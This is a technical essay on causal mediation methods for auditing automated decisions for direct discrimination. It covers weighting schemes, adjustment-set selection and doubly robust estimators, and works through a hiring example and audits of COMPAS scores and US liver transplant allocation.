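A CDE(m) that is constant across m does not always equal the NDE. In the hiring example, CDE(m) is zero for every m, but the NDE is −12. Teaching material on mediation often treats the two as equal whenever CDE(m) is constant, as the course notes *Types of path-specific causal mediation effects* do.

An auditor who wants to use the shortcut has to check within each region that the direct effect doesn't change with the certificate. If d(0,c) and d(1,c) are equal in each region, every way of weighting the certificate values gives the same answer there, and therefore the same average over regions. Here the direct effect is 40 points higher with a certificate in the south and 40 points lower with one in the north. CDE(m) averages over regions, so these differences cancel and CDE(m) is the same for both certificate values.

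Population-level tests for interaction fail in the same way. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (Plečko, 2024) defines the interaction between direct and indirect effects as the change in the direct effect when the mediators shift from their values under one exposure to their values under the other, and tests whether this change is zero. *Ratio-of-mediator-probability weighting for causal mediation analysis* (Linden, 2026) uses the same quantity with the opposite sign. In the hiring example, the direct effect is −12 with either group's certificates, so the interaction is exactly zero even though cell effects differ by 40 points.

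Plečko wants to find out when a simpler decomposition is enough, and for that purpose the zero is correct, since −12 and −4 add up to exactly −16. But the zero doesn't show that the model treats group the same way everywhere, because the interaction in Plečko's version is −8 points in the north and +8 in the south when calculated separately. Plečko also considers interactions within narrower parts of the population, and an audit needs that finer analysis.

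### Different targets and biased estimates

When the log meets the identification conditions, a joint interaction does not itself cause bias, because the derivation of the adjustment formula does not restrict how the direct effect d(m,c) varies.

Ghassami's simulations illustrate the distinction. In one, an exposure makes a mediator more common, and the exposure's direct effect is 0.8 without the mediator and 1.8 with it. The true conditional average is 1.353 and the true NDE is 1.209. Over 500 simulated datasets of 2,000 cases, their estimators averaged 1.355 and 1.212. In a second simulation, with a constant effect of 0.8, both averaged about 0.80. Ghassami attributes the disagreement to a difference in estimands, the quantities being estimated, rather than to a failure of either estimator. However, the outcome model was correct in every simulation and the effect never varied with the confounder,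 so these results illustrate the additive row of the table and provide little evidence of how well estimators perform under joint variation.

Ghassami also analysed American health survey data on 4,287 adults to estimate how a high level of PFAS, a class of industrial chemicals, affects uric acid apart from any effect through kidney function. Conditional weights gave an increase of 0.25 mg/dL, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.45. The NDE formula gave an increase of 0.10 mg/dL, with an interval of −0.03 to 0.23. Only the first interval excludes zero, so a reader would conclude that there is a direct effect only from the first estimate. The two estimates came from different kinds of estimator, so the weights may not explain the whole difference.

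Kidney function could be either a mediator or a confounder, because the chemicals may harm the kidneys, but weak kidneys also clear the chemicals more slowly. Fairness audits have the same difficulty with variables such as education in the census data. Ghassami proves that no single formula gives both the total effect when such a variable is a confounder and the NDE when it is a mediator. The conditional average gives the total effect when the variable is a confounder and a well-defined direct effect when it is a mediator. Among weightings chosen without looking at the outcomes, it is the only one that always does so. An auditor who cannot determine whether education is a mediator or a confounder therefore has a further reason to prefer conditional weights, though the meaning of the result still depends on which it is.

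### Where the interaction does harm

Opposite effects can cancel in an average, and splitting the applicants more finely can reveal them. In an example from Plečko and Bareinboim's *Causal Fairness Analysis*, a start-up is 20 percentage points less likely to hire young women than young men, and 20 points less likely to hire older men than older women. The two age groups are equally large, so the NDE is zero. Restricting the calculation to female applicants gives a disadvantage of 3.6 points, because women in the example are more often young. Splitting by age shows the full 20-point effect in each group.

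Plečko and Bareinboim call one measure more powerful than another if the second is zero whenever the first is. By this standard, effects within strata are more powerful than population averages, and effects within finer strata are more powerful still. In the hiring example, the conditional WCDE is −12 in both regions, but dividing each region by certificate status shows that a fifth of applicants are in cells where group 1 has an advantage.

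Estimating direct effects within subgroups can also help a defendant. In a second start-up example, men have a direct advantage of about 9 points overall, but none among applicants with more than 20 years of education. The company argues that it cares mainly about highly educated candidates and treats men and women in that group equally. The claim of equal treatment is accurate, but the group makes up only about 8% of applicants.

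A linear regression without interactions has a single coefficient for group, which serves for every CDE(m) and, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* points out, for the NDE as well. The model therefore assumes that these effects are equal, but the auditor needs to know how they differ. Let p be the share of a cell's applicants who belong to group 1. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (Hazlett and Shinkre, 2024) shows that when the effects differ and p is the sum of a certificate term and a region term, the regression weights each cell effect by the cell's size times p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the cell has equal numbers from each group.

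That condition on p holds in the hiring example. In the two cells where the direct effect is −20, group 1 makes up 56% and 44% of applicants, and p(1 − p) is 0.246. In the other two, group 1 makes up 25% and 75%, and p(1 − p) is 0.188. The negative cells therefore get 84% of the weight although they hold 80% of the applicants, and the coefficient is −13.6. When p does not have this additive form, the baseline advancement rates can also affect the coefficient, as they did for the group-blind model, whose coefficient was −11.4.

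Unequal group sizes also distort the coefficient. Słoczyński (2018), in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous*, shows that the coefficient combines two quantities and gives more weight to the one for the smaller group. Under certain conditions, these quantities are the average effects in the two groups. If few applicants belong to group 1, the coefficient may mostly describe the direct effect in the cells where those applicants are.

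Hazlett and Shinkre recommend fitting a separate regression for each group, which amounts to interacting group with every covariate, and then averaging the predicted differences. They state that this requires the outcome to be linear in the covariates within each group. In the hiring example, group 1 does not meet this condition when certificate and region are the only covariates. The separate regressions again give an average of −13.6, with CDE(0) estimated at −5.6 and CDE(1) at −21.6, although both are actually zero. Because the fitted effects are additive by construction, the marginal and conditional averages agree, and the auditor gets no warning. Adding the product of certificate and region to each group's regression fixes this, because the model can then fit a separate value for each of the eight combinations of group, certificate and region.

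Marginal weights can also rely heavily on cells that have few rows in the log. Certified southerners make up 10% of applicants, but marginal weights treat them as 25%. Only 2.5% of applicants are certified southerners from group 1, so a log of 1,000 rows contains about 25 of them. Lin and colleagues' estimator corrects its predictions using the ratio P(m)P(c)/P(m,c,a), which is 10 for these applicants and 1.1 for uncertified southerners from group 1. In Linden's simulations of a related weighting method for natural effects, concentrated weights could make estimates unstable even when every model was correct.

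The interaction distorts the audit most when the log omits C. If nobody recorded region, the auditor can compare groups only by certificate status, and finds a direct effect of −10 points among applicants without a certificate and −15 among those with one, although both controlled direct effects are zero. The two estimates average −12.5, which happens to be close to the conditional WCDE, but the log would give the auditor no indication of this or of group 1's advantage in two of the four cells.

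### Estimating and reporting the cell effects

The auditor can avoid this problem by estimating the effect in each cell before averaging. In the hiring example, the auditor computes eight advancement rates and four differences, with a confidence interval for each. If there is too little data to estimate separate rates in every cell, the auditor needs a model that includes at least a three-way interaction between group, certificate and region.

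With two values each for M and C, the coefficient on the three-way term equals the bracket in the short gap formula, −80 points here. Testing whether it is zero tests whether the cell effects are additive. In a log of 1,000 applicants, its standard error would be about 15 points, so the auditor would almost certainly detect an interaction this large. The test would miss a bracket of 16 points about four times in five, and a bracket of that size would separate the two weightings by 2.4 points. Failing to reject additivity in a small log is therefore a poor reason to report only one average. With many cells, some effects will also look large by chance, so the auditor should correct for the number of comparisons.

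The audit should then report both weighted averages, the effect in each cell, and the number of applicants from each group in each cell. The conditional average describes the people who applied, while the marginal average shows what would happen if certificates were no longer associated with region. If the two averages agree, the choice of weights made little difference to the result.

An auditor who also needs the NDE can compute it from the same cell effects, or use Ghassami's bound on how far it can be from the conditional average. To calculate the bound, the auditor multiplies the range of the direct effect within each region by the difference between group 0's certificate distribution and the pooled one, then averages over regions. In the hiring example, the bound is 40 points times 0.1, or 4 points, so the NDE must lie between −16 and −8.

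## Choosing what to adjust for and estimating the effect

The cells in the hiring example combine certificate status with region, but a real log may also record course attendance, referrals and dozens of other fields. The auditor has to choose an adjustment set, the variables to hold fixed or average over when computing the effect. Several sets can correctly estimate the same effect with very different precision, and some correctly estimate a different effect. We assume for now that the auditor knows the causal diagram.

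### Three conditions for a valid set

Lin and colleagues give three conditions under which a set identifies their version of the weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE), the one with marginal weights P(m):

- **C1.** The set blocks every mediated path. Each chain of arrows that runs from group to the decision through other variables must contain at least one member of the set.
- **C2.** The set identifies a controlled direct effect. With its mediators held fixed and its other variables averaged over, no common cause may distort the comparison between groups.
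- **C3.** A mediator that directly affects the decision may stay out of the set only if, given the mediators kept, it is independent of group and of the other causes of the decision.

C2 can be hard to check because, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet found a complete graphical criterion for the controlled direct effect. Auditors are most likely to overlook C3. In one of the paper's examples, the pair {B1, G2} identifies a controlled direct effect but not the WCDE.

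The hiring example can fail in the same way. Suppose 75% of group 0 and 25% of group 1 take a preparation course, which affects the decision only by helping people earn the certificate. In the north, everyone who takes the course earns the certificate, as do 60% of those who skip it. In the south, the shares are 40% and zero. These figures reproduce the certificate rates used so far (90% and 70% in the north, 30% and 10% in the south). An auditor who adjusts for the course alone, leaving out certificate and region, finds:

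| | Group 0 advance | Group 1 advance | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the course | 64% | 52% | −12 |
| Skipped the course | 56% | 44% | −12 |

Both differences are controlled direct effects. If everyone took the course, group 1's advancement rate would be 12 percentage points lower than group 0's. The course blocks the only mediated path, so C1 and C2 hold. But the marginally weighted WCDE, which is defined over the certificate, is zero in this example. C3 fails because certificate status still depends on region among people with the same course status, and region affects the decision. Also holding fixed another mediator, such as a referral unrelated to region, would not make C3 hold.

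The −12 is also the conditional WCDE, because averaging over course attendance leaves each region with its own certificate rate, as conditional weights do. This holds as long as region does not affect who takes the course. The part of C3 about other causes of the decision is therefore needed specifically for the marginal weights. An auditor who wanted the conditional average could have adjusted for the course alone and got a correct but less precise estimate.

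### The most precise set

In a large log, adjusting for all direct causes of the decision except group gives the smallest variance of any valid adjustment set. In the hiring example, those causes are certificate and region. For an automated decision, the direct causes are the model's input fields, so the vendor's documentation may already list them. Without such a list, the auditor has to learn them from the data.

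To see why this set is best, start from any valid set and change it in four steps, none of which can raise the variance:

1. Add any missing direct causes that group does not affect, such as region. If the set was valid, these are unrelated to group and to the mediators already in it, so adding them doesn't make the groups harder to compare. They do make decisions easier to predict, which reduces noise.
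2. Add any missing mediators that are direct causes, such as the certificate. C3 plays the same part here, since it guarantees that the new mediator carries no further information about group or the other causes.
3. Remove mediators that are not direct causes, such as course attendance. Once certificate status is fixed, the course doesn't help predict the decision, and splitting applicants by it leaves fewer people to compare in each cell.
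4. Remove everything else that is not a direct cause, for the same reason.

Keeping the course in the adjustment set can make the estimate impossible to compute, not just noisier. With marginal weights, an auditor who adjusts for course, certificate and region together needs the advancement rate of southerners who skipped the course but hold a certificate, and these figures include no such people.

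For a total effect, however, which statisticians usually call the average treatment effect, the auditor must not adjust for mediators. Holding the certificate fixed, for example, would remove part of the effect being measured. Rotnitzky and Smucler (2019), in *Efficient adjustment sets for population average treatment effect estimation*, proved that a graphical rule first found for linear models also picks the adjustment set that gives the most precise estimate when the analyst makes no assumption about the shape of the relationships. In the hiring example, the rule picks region alone. Region is unrelated to group there, so the auditor does not need it to remove bias, but adjusting for it still reduces noise.

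Rotnitzky and Smucler also found that when the earlier cause affects a confounder, as group affected experience in the discussion of the sequential g-formula, there may be no adjustment set that is always the most precise. They give an example in which two distributions fit the same diagram, but a different set is most precise under each. An auditor can avoid this problem by treating experience as another mediator to hold fixed, but one who wants to count the effect through experience as direct cannot rely on the diagram alone to find the most precise set.

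### What each applicant adds to the estimate

The comparison of variances rests on the influence function, which measures how far a single record moves the estimate. In a large log, the variance of a well-behaved estimator is the variance of this function divided by the number of records. Write μ(a,m,c) for the advancement rate in group a with certificate status m in region c, and R(c) = Σ_m P(m) d(m,c) for the direct effect in region c under the pool's overall certificate rate. For the marginally weighted WCDE, an applicant with values A, M, C and Y contributes

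± [P(M)P(C) / P(M,C,A)] × [Y − μ(A,M,C)] + [CDE(M) − WCDE] + [R(C) − WCDE]

with a plus sign for group 1 and a minus sign for group 0.

The first term multiplies Y − μ, the gap between the applicant's decision and the usual rate for similar applicants, by a ratio. The ratio compares the WCDE's weight on the applicant's combination of certificate and region with how often that combination occurs in the applicant's group. Suppose a certified southerner from group 1 has a usual advancement rate of 90% and a ratio of 10. If the model rejects this person, the term is 10 × (0 − 0.9) = −9. In a log of 1,000 rows, that lowers the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. Rejecting an uncertified southerner from group 1 lowers it by only 0.03 points.

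The other two terms arise because the auditor estimates P(m) and P(c) from the same log. In the earlier model, where CDE(0) = −10, CDE(1) = 0 and the WCDE is −3, the second term is −7 for each uncertified applicant and +3 for each certified applicant, since one more uncertified applicant moves the average slightly toward −10. The third term does the same for regions. Both terms are zero in the main hiring example, where every CDE(m) and every R(c) is zero.

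This leads to an estimator. The auditor fits a model for μ, computes the cell effects it implies and averages them with weights P(m)P(c). The auditor then corrects this plug-in estimate by adding the average of the first term over all applicants. The result is doubly robust, meaning that in a large log it is right if either the outcome model or the ratio is right. In such a log, the correction is close to zero if the outcome model is right, and it cancels the plug-in estimate's error if only the ratio is right. Statisticians have used such methods for total effects for decades, and *Semiparametric theory for causal mediation analysis* notes that similar ones exist for controlled direct effects.

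The regression without interactions gave a direct effect of −13.6 points in every cell, so the plug-in estimate is −13.6, although the true marginal WCDE is zero. With the correct ratio, the correction is +13.6, which brings the final estimate to zero. The estimator that Lin and colleagues print contains a factor of 1/(2n), where n is the number of cases. This factor halves the correction and would leave the estimate in this example at −6.8. An auditor who implements the method should add the full correction.

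### Why strong dependence makes the estimate unstable

The ratio P(m)P(c)/P(m,c,a) has the product of two overall shares on top and the actual share of a cell underneath. When certificate and region are closely linked, some combinations become rare, but the product on top doesn't shrink with them. Suppose that half the applicants live in each region, that group affects neither region nor certificate, and that decisions are equally variable in every cell. The table shows what happens as the two regions' certificate rates move apart:

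| Hold a certificate (north / south) | Largest ratio | Variance from the first term, relative to no dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 80% / 20% | 5 | 1.6 |
| 90% / 10% | 10 | 2.8 |
| 99% / 1% | 100 | 25 |

In the last row, the auditor needs about 25 times as many records to get the same precision. With conditional weights, the numerator is P(m,c) instead, so the ratio is 1 divided by the group's share of the cell. This ratio stays at 2 in every row, and the variance doesn't change.

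The dependence increases the standard error less in the main hiring example. With a log of 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 3.9 points for the marginal average and 3.1 for the conditional one. If the auditor estimates the conditional average from the course alone, the standard error rises to 3.6, so the direct causes are the better choice for those weights too.

Automated decisions make estimation easier when the model is deterministic and the adjustment set contains every field it reads, because all applicants with the same group and inputs then get the same decision. The residual Y − μ is zero, so even multiplying it by a ratio of 100 has no effect. One record per cell is enough, but with forty inputs most cells will have no records, so the auditor still has to rely on a fitted model to predict the decisions there.

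### Results on test data

Lin and colleagues compared adjustment sets on synthetic and semi-synthetic data. With 2,000 cases, the estimate's variance was 0.0006 for the best set and 0.0016 and 0.0075 for two others. Variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of cases, so those two sets would need about 5,300 and 25,000 cases to match the best one.

One exception was a network called SIGNALING, where the best set did not outperform the others at small sample sizes. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns large samples. Adjusting for the full list of direct causes can divide a short log into so many cells that some are empty. Even in the hiring example, with only eight cells, a log of 100 applicants would leave at least one of the two rarest cells empty about 15% of the time. An auditor with a short log might reasonably prefer a smaller valid set, after checking that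 it satisfies C3.

These experiments are good evidence about precision when the causal diagram is right. They don't test whether an auditor could draw the right diagram for a real lender or employer, and an omitted common cause would bias the estimate from any of the adjustment sets.

### Estimators for conditional weights and natural effects

An auditor who wants the conditional WCDE, Hoshino's version, can use standard software for average treatment effects and enter the mediators as if they were ordinary covariates. Each applicant then contributes

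± [Y − μ(A,M,C)] / P(A given M,C) + d(M,C) − WCDE

The estimate is a controlled direct effect because the mediators are held fixed. The software labels it an average treatment effect, which is computed with the same arithmetic.

*Optimal Covariate Adjustment beyond the Average Treatment Effect* (Okubo, 2026) studies average effects in which each person's weight depends on how likely they were to be treated. Among smooth, positive weights, only constant ones guarantee that adjusting for an additional predictor of the outcome that is unrelated to treatment never reduces precision. For the average effect among treated people, the causal diagram alone does not determine which adjustment set is best. In 10 of 49 randomly generated structures, the best set for the whole population differed from the best set for the treated, and using the wrong one raised the variance by 2.9% to 25.9%.

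This matters for the natural direct effect (NDE). When group and confounders are unrelated, as in the hiring example, the NDE is the average cell effect among group 0's applicants, so it has the same form as an average effect over the treated or untreated. Okubo considers only covariates that precede the treatment, so the theorem does not strictly cover mediators. It is still a reason not to assume that adjusting for the direct causes of the decision gives the most precise estimate of the NDE.

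Overlap weights are worse because the quantity being estimated can depend on the adjustment set. These are the p(1 − p) weights behind the regression coefficient of −13.6 points in the hiring example. Adding course attendance to certificate and region changes no cell effect but moves the overlap-weighted average to −12 points. Two auditors using the same log but different defensible adjustment sets would report different numbers even if neither made an estimation error.

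For the NDE itself, Linden describes a method that needs no model of the decision. The auditor takes the applicants from group 1 and weights each by

P(m given A = 0, c) / P(m given A = 1, c)

so that their certificates match group 0's within each region. Certified southerners get a weight of 0.3/0.1 = 3, and uncertified northerners get 0.1/0.3 = 0.33. The weighted advancement rate in group 1 is 50%, and subtracting group 0's actual 62% gives the NDE of −12. If group were related to region, the auditor would need a second set of weights to correct for that. In Linden's simulations, leaving out the second set produced a larger bias in the direct effect than making no adjustment at all.

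Linden recommends checking how concentrated the weights are by computing the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each applicant's weight. It gives the number of equally weighted applicants that would carry about the same information. For the 500 group 1 applicants in a log of 1,000, scaling the weights to average 1 gives:

| Target | Largest weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
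| Conditional WCDE | 2 | 463 |
| NDE | 3 | 380 |
| Marginal WCDE | 5 | 252 |

Continuous mediators can reduce the effective sample size much more. In one of Linden's simulations, the mediator's spread depended strongly on treatment and covariates. Even with 5,000 cases and a correctly modelled mediator, the smallest effective sample size averaged 15.5% of the group's actual size.

A model with many inputs also makes P(m given a, c) hard to estimate, because m is a long list of values. Bayes' rule lets the auditor instead predict group from the mediators and confounders, which needs only two classifiers. But the classifiers have to be good. In Linden's tests, a simple version of this method removed less than half the bias when the spread of a continuous mediator and the covariates' effects on it differed between groups.

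Standard errors that treat estimated weights as known were unreliable in the same simulations, sometimes too small and sometimes too large. The bootstrap, which resamples the log and refits every model each time, generally did better. Auditors who prefer not to rely on weights alone can combine them with an outcome model, as in the doubly robust estimator above. *Efficient causal mediation analysis with the natural and interventional effects* describes estimators of this kind that use machine learning for the component models and can remain correct when some of those models are wrong.

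## Two audits from decision records: COMPAS scores and liver transplants

The direct causes of a decision form the most precise adjustment set, but an auditor without the vendor's documentation may not know which logged fields they are. Maasch and colleagues designed LD3 (local discovery for direct discrimination) to find them from the log. Using it, they reported a direct effect of race on risk scores for criminal defendants in Florida and of sex on the allocation of donor livers in the United States. Both sets of records lack variables that could produce such an effect even if no one used race or sex.

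### How LD3 looks for direct causes

LD3 is a causal discovery method, meaning that it infers causal arrows from patterns of statistical dependence. Most such methods try to draw the whole diagram, while LD3 looks only for arrows into the decision. Suppose the employer's log holds group, certificate, region, course attendance and a few irrelevant fields. LD3 would then proceed as follows:

1. Drop every field that is unrelated to both group and decision, such as the weekday of the application.
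2. Drop every field whose link with the decision disappears among people of the same group. A newsletter that group 1 reads more often, and that has no influence on the model, would go here.
3. Set aside every field that is unrelated to group in the whole pool but related to it among people with the same decision. Region behaves this way because group and region both influence who advances.
4. Keep each remaining field only if it is still related to the decision when group, the set-aside fields and all the other remaining fields are held fixed. The certificate passes and the course fails.
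5. Apply a similar test to each field set aside in step 3. Region passes.
6. Test whether group and decision are still related when the mediators and confounders kept in step 4 are held fixed. If they are, report group as a direct cause.

LD3 outputs whether there is a direct effect and lists the other direct causes, here certificate and region. The auditor then uses the list to estimate the weighted controlled direct effect (WCDE). LD3 does not distinguish mediators from confounders, so it can't measure how much of a gap passes through the certificate.

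Maasch and colleagues rely on two main assumptions. The decision must not affect other fields in the log, so an auditor would first have to remove any notes a recruiter wrote after the decision. The log must also contain every direct cause of the decision. In addition, they assume that effects never cancel so exactly that a real cause looks unrelated to the decision.

Maasch and colleagues tested the second assumption by hiding variables in simulated data with a true direct effect of 1.25. Hiding either of two confounders that directly affected the outcome raised the average estimate to about 1.7. Hiding one of the direct causes on a mediated path did not harm the estimate, because LD3 kept an earlier variable on the same path instead. LD3 also needs a fairly large log. On a simulated model of Tuscan grape growing, it found 55% of the direct causes with 250 cases and 95% with 1,000, although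 every variable it identified was correct.

Step 6, as printed, does not hold region or the other set-aside fields fixed, and this matters in the hiring example. In the earlier figures, 56% of group 0's certificate holders come from the north, against 75% of group 1's. Suppose a model does not use group, but adds 20 percentage points to an applicant's chance of advancing for being from the north and 20 for holding a certificate. Group 1's advancement rate would then be 3.75 points higher than group 0's among certified applicants and 1.7 points higher among uncertified ones. In a large log, step 6 would therefore report a direct effect that does not exist. The WCDE estimate would correctly be zero, because its adjustment set includes region. Holding the whole adjustment set fixed in step 6 would repair the flaw.

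### COMPAS scores

The news organisation ProPublica collected COMPAS scores and criminal records from Broward County, Florida, and reported in 2016 that the score was biased against Black defendants. Maasch and colleagues used ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants, 3,696 Black and 2,454 white. Of the 11 features they list, two are the outcomes they studied and two are codings of race. The other seven are candidate causes: sex, age band, number of prior offences, degree of the current charge, and three counts of juvenile offences.

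The COMPAS score runs from 1 to 10. Black defendants average 5.4 and white defendants 3.7, a gap of 1.6 points. LD3 identified race as a direct cause of the score at all three significance levels tried. The WCDE was about 0.7 points (p < 0.001), so roughly 40% of the gap remained after adjustment.

For actual reoffending within two years, the WCDE was between 0.3 and 0.7 percentage points, with p-values of 0.87, 0.68 and 0.77. These p-values concern only the average effect, so they don't rule out a direct effect of race on reoffending. In the same runs, step 6 identified race as a direct cause at two of the three significance levels. Effects of opposite sign might have cancelled in the average, or the test might have produced a false positive because it splits defendants into many small cells.

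The estimates may also be weighted differently from the WCDE as defined. Maasch and colleagues used double machine learning, which predicts race and the outcome from the adjustment set and then relates the two sets of residuals. The usual version assumes a constant effect. If the effect varies, the result is an average with overlap weights.

### Missing questionnaire answers

Equivant (formerly Northpointe), which develops and sells COMPAS, has published a formula for the score that has no race term. The formula combines current age and age at first arrest with "subscales" built from a questionnaire. The questionnaire has 137 items, but Equivant says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of them do not enter the risk score.

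In *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) compared the documented inputs with the public records. The general reoffending score uses 26 questionnaire items. Public records supply all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. LD3's assumption that the log contains every direct cause therefore fails.

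A missing item can easily produce a direct effect of the size LD3 found. Suppose difficulty finding work adds 2 points to the score, and that among defendants with the same age and record, 60% of Black defendants and 30% of white defendants report such difficulty. The score does not use race, but Black defendants in this group score 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 points higher on average, and an audit that omits the work item attributes the 0.6 points to race.

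The reoffending result gives a limited check on this explanation. If the missing items are valid risk factors and more common among Black defendants, then Black defendants should reoffend more often than white defendants with the same logged record. LD3 found almost no such difference. This could mean that the missing items raise Black defendants' scores without predicting their behaviour, which would be a serious criticism of the score even if race is not an input. But the 95% confidence intervals reach about 3.5 percentage points, so a modest difference in reoffending remains possible. ProPublica's two-year data also include too many reoffenders because of an error in how ProPublica built them, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*.

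### The dispute over age

Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica's finding about race depended on a wrong assumption about age. ProPublica fitted a regression with three age bands, which treats everyone in a band as the same age. To estimate how the score actually varies with age, Rudin and colleagues found the lowest score at each age. A defendant with no criminal history before the current arrest should have roughly the lowest score possible at that age, so these defendants show how age alone affects the score.

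Judging by the lowest scores at each age, the underlying raw score falls more slowly at older ages: by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.033 until about 50, and 0.021 after that. The method assumes that each input adds separately to the score and that the data include people with the lowest possible value on every subscale. Rudin and colleagues could not check the second assumption for the two subscales missing from the public records.

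Their curve shows how age bands can produce a false effect of race. Suppose every defendant in the 25–45 band is either 27 or 42. On the curve, a 27-year-old scores 0.65 raw points higher than a 42-year-old. If 60% of Black defendants and 40% of white defendants in the band are 27, Black defendants score 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.13 points higher on average. In a regression that adjusts for age only by band, this difference appears as an effect of race.

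The LD3 analysis has the same weakness, because it also used age bands, and Black defendants in the file are on average five years younger than white ones. Estimating with random forests doesn't help, since they cannot recover age differences within a band.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted their age curve from the score and tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. Including race reduced the typical prediction error from 0.573 to 0.562 in a linear model and from 0.521 to 0.506 with boosted decision trees. They concluded that the score depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

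These small reductions are compatible with a sizable coefficient on race. In a linear model, adding a variable lowers the mean squared error by its squared coefficient times the variance that the other variables leave unexplained. For a yes-or-no variable such as being Black, that variance is at most 0.25. The mean squared error fell by 0.573² − 0.562², or about 0.0125, so the coefficient is about √(0.0125/0.25) = 0.22 raw points. On the fitted curve, that equals the effect of four years of age for a defendant under 33. The coefficient could come from the missing questionnaire items, so it doesn't show that the score uses race. Rudin and colleagues showed that ProPublica's regression was unreliable, but not that the difference by race is negligible.

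The developer's reply partly supports Rudin, Wang and Coker on age. According to their 2020 paper, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, the company called the published formula "informal" and said the guide left out transformations of variables. It also said the score counts arrests, whereas their analysis counted charges. When they switched to arrests, the relationship between criminal history and the score became somewhat clearer.

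Equivant also rejects the charge of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* says the score is equally accurate for Black and white defendants. But a score can be equally accurate for both groups and still rise or fall when race changes.

The LD3 audit therefore supports only the conclusion that Black defendants receive higher scores than white defendants who match on the logged fields. It does not show that COMPAS uses race. ProPublica's file includes age in years, so anyone can already repeat part of the analysis with it. The rest would require the 22 missing questionnaire answers, age at first arrest, and the full formula with its transformations. If race is not an input, the direct effect would be zero once every input is held fixed, and the remaining dispute would be about whether questions about work or drug use belong in a risk score.

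### Liver transplants

American patients who need a liver join a national waiting list, which ranks them by medical urgency, compatibility and location, among other criteria. The main measure of urgency is MELD, a score calculated from blood tests. Maasch and colleagues studied whether sex directly affects who receives a transplant, using data on 21,101 adult patients from 2017–2019 and 22,807 from 2020–2022.

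LD3 identified sex as a direct cause in both periods. The estimated effect was between 2.5 and 3.3 percentage points, with every p-value below 0.005. The unadjusted difference in the earlier period was 4.9 points. The published tables do not show which sex the positive sign favours, but earlier studies cited by Maasch and colleagues found that women had less access to transplants, so the effect presumably favours men.

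Sex may affect who receives a liver through body size, because a large donor liver may not fit a small patient. Women on the list in the earlier period averaged 162 cm and 76 kg, compared with 176 cm and 91 kg for men. LD3 kept weight in every adjustment set but always dropped height. This is weak evidence that height doesn't matter, because step 4 holds nearly all the other fields fixed at once. That splits even 21,000 patients into mostly tiny cells, where a test will miss all but strong effects. If height matters among patients of the same weight, the reported direct effect of sex includes the effect that passes through height.

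Kidney function is another. MELD uses creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Women tend to have less muscle and therefore produce less creatinine, so a woman can have worse kidney function than a man with the same reading. The data contain MELD at listing but no separate kidney measure.

A man and a woman with the same MELD score get the same priority for urgency. The underestimate lowers women's scores, so much of its effect passes through MELD and is not part of the direct effect. But if women are sicker than men with the same score, more of them may die or become too ill for surgery while they wait. Fewer women would then receive a liver, and the audit would count the difference as a direct effect of sex. The logged score also dates from the time of listing, so it does not show how fast a patient's condition worsened afterwards.

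The outcome also results from many decisions. A computer ranks patients for each donated organ, surgeons accept or decline offers, and some patients leave the list. The audit supports the finding that a sex difference remains after adjustment for the recorded fields, but it cannot identify which of these steps produced the difference. To identify the step, an auditor would need to know why each patient left the list and have a record of every offer, with the patient's current MELD score and kidney measures, the donor's size, and the surgeon's response and reason. If women ranked as high as men with the same current test results but received fewer suitable offers, body size would be the likely cause.

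### A direct effect added on purpose

In July 2023 the transplant network adopted a new version of the score, MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points for female patients. The data end in October 2022, so this change did not affect the estimates above.

An audit that holds the blood results fixed would now find a direct effect of sex on the score, because the formula adds 1.33 points for women. The points are meant to make women's scores better reflect their risk of dying without a transplant. For a patient with normal albumin (a blood protein that MELD 3.0 also uses), they offset a creatinine reading about 11% lower. An auditor who treated every direct effect as unfair would recommend removing the points, which would bring back the underestimate of women's risk.

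Whether the audit detects the rule depends on which mediators the auditor holds fixed. If the auditor fixes the MELD score instead of the blood results, the added points become part of the mediator, and the direct effect on transplants no longer includes them. An audit of MELD 3.0 should therefore also compare men's and women's death rates on the waiting list at the same score. If women with a given score still die more often than men, the correction is too small.

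### How the answer changes with the discovery method

Maasch and colleagues also ran two other discovery methods on both datasets. PC, a standard algorithm, starts by connecting every pair of variables, removes the links that independence tests contradict, and then orients as many of the remaining links as it can. LDECC searches only the neighbourhood of chosen variables. The methods chose different adjustment sets for COMPAS, and the estimates changed accordingly:

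| Outcome | Variables adjusted for | Chosen by | Estimated effect of race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Charge degree | LDECC | 1.56 points |
| Score | Age band, prior offences | PC, LDECC | 0.71 points |
| Score | Age band, prior offences, charge degree, juvenile felonies | LD3 | 0.69 points |
| Reoffending | Age band, sex | LDECC | 8.2 percentage points |
| Reoffending | Prior offences | PC | 5.8 percentage points |
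| Reoffending | Age band, prior offences | LDECC | 1.2 percentage points (not significant) |
| Reoffending | Age band, prior offences, charge degree, sex | LD3 | 0.3 percentage points (not significant) |

The estimates depend mainly on whether the set contains both age and prior offences. Once it does, the other variables make little difference. Changing only the significance level switched the results of both PC and LDECC between a strongly significant effect on reoffending and none, so an auditor who ran either method once could have reported either result.

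On the liver data, all three methods indicated a direct effect of sex, but PC and LDECC often left out known parts of the allocation policy. In one run, PC selected no variables to adjust for. Its output also included arrows from weight to sex and from blood type to age, which are impossible. PC ran between 36,000 and 73,000 tests per analysis, while LD3 ran at most 75.

*Local Markov Equivalence for PC-style Local Causal Discovery* (2025) develops another local method that can help identify a controlled direct effect. The paper shows which false links such a search can produce, and the method needs weaker assumptions than learning the full diagram. That may make the learned arrows more reliable, but no search can include variables missing from the logs.

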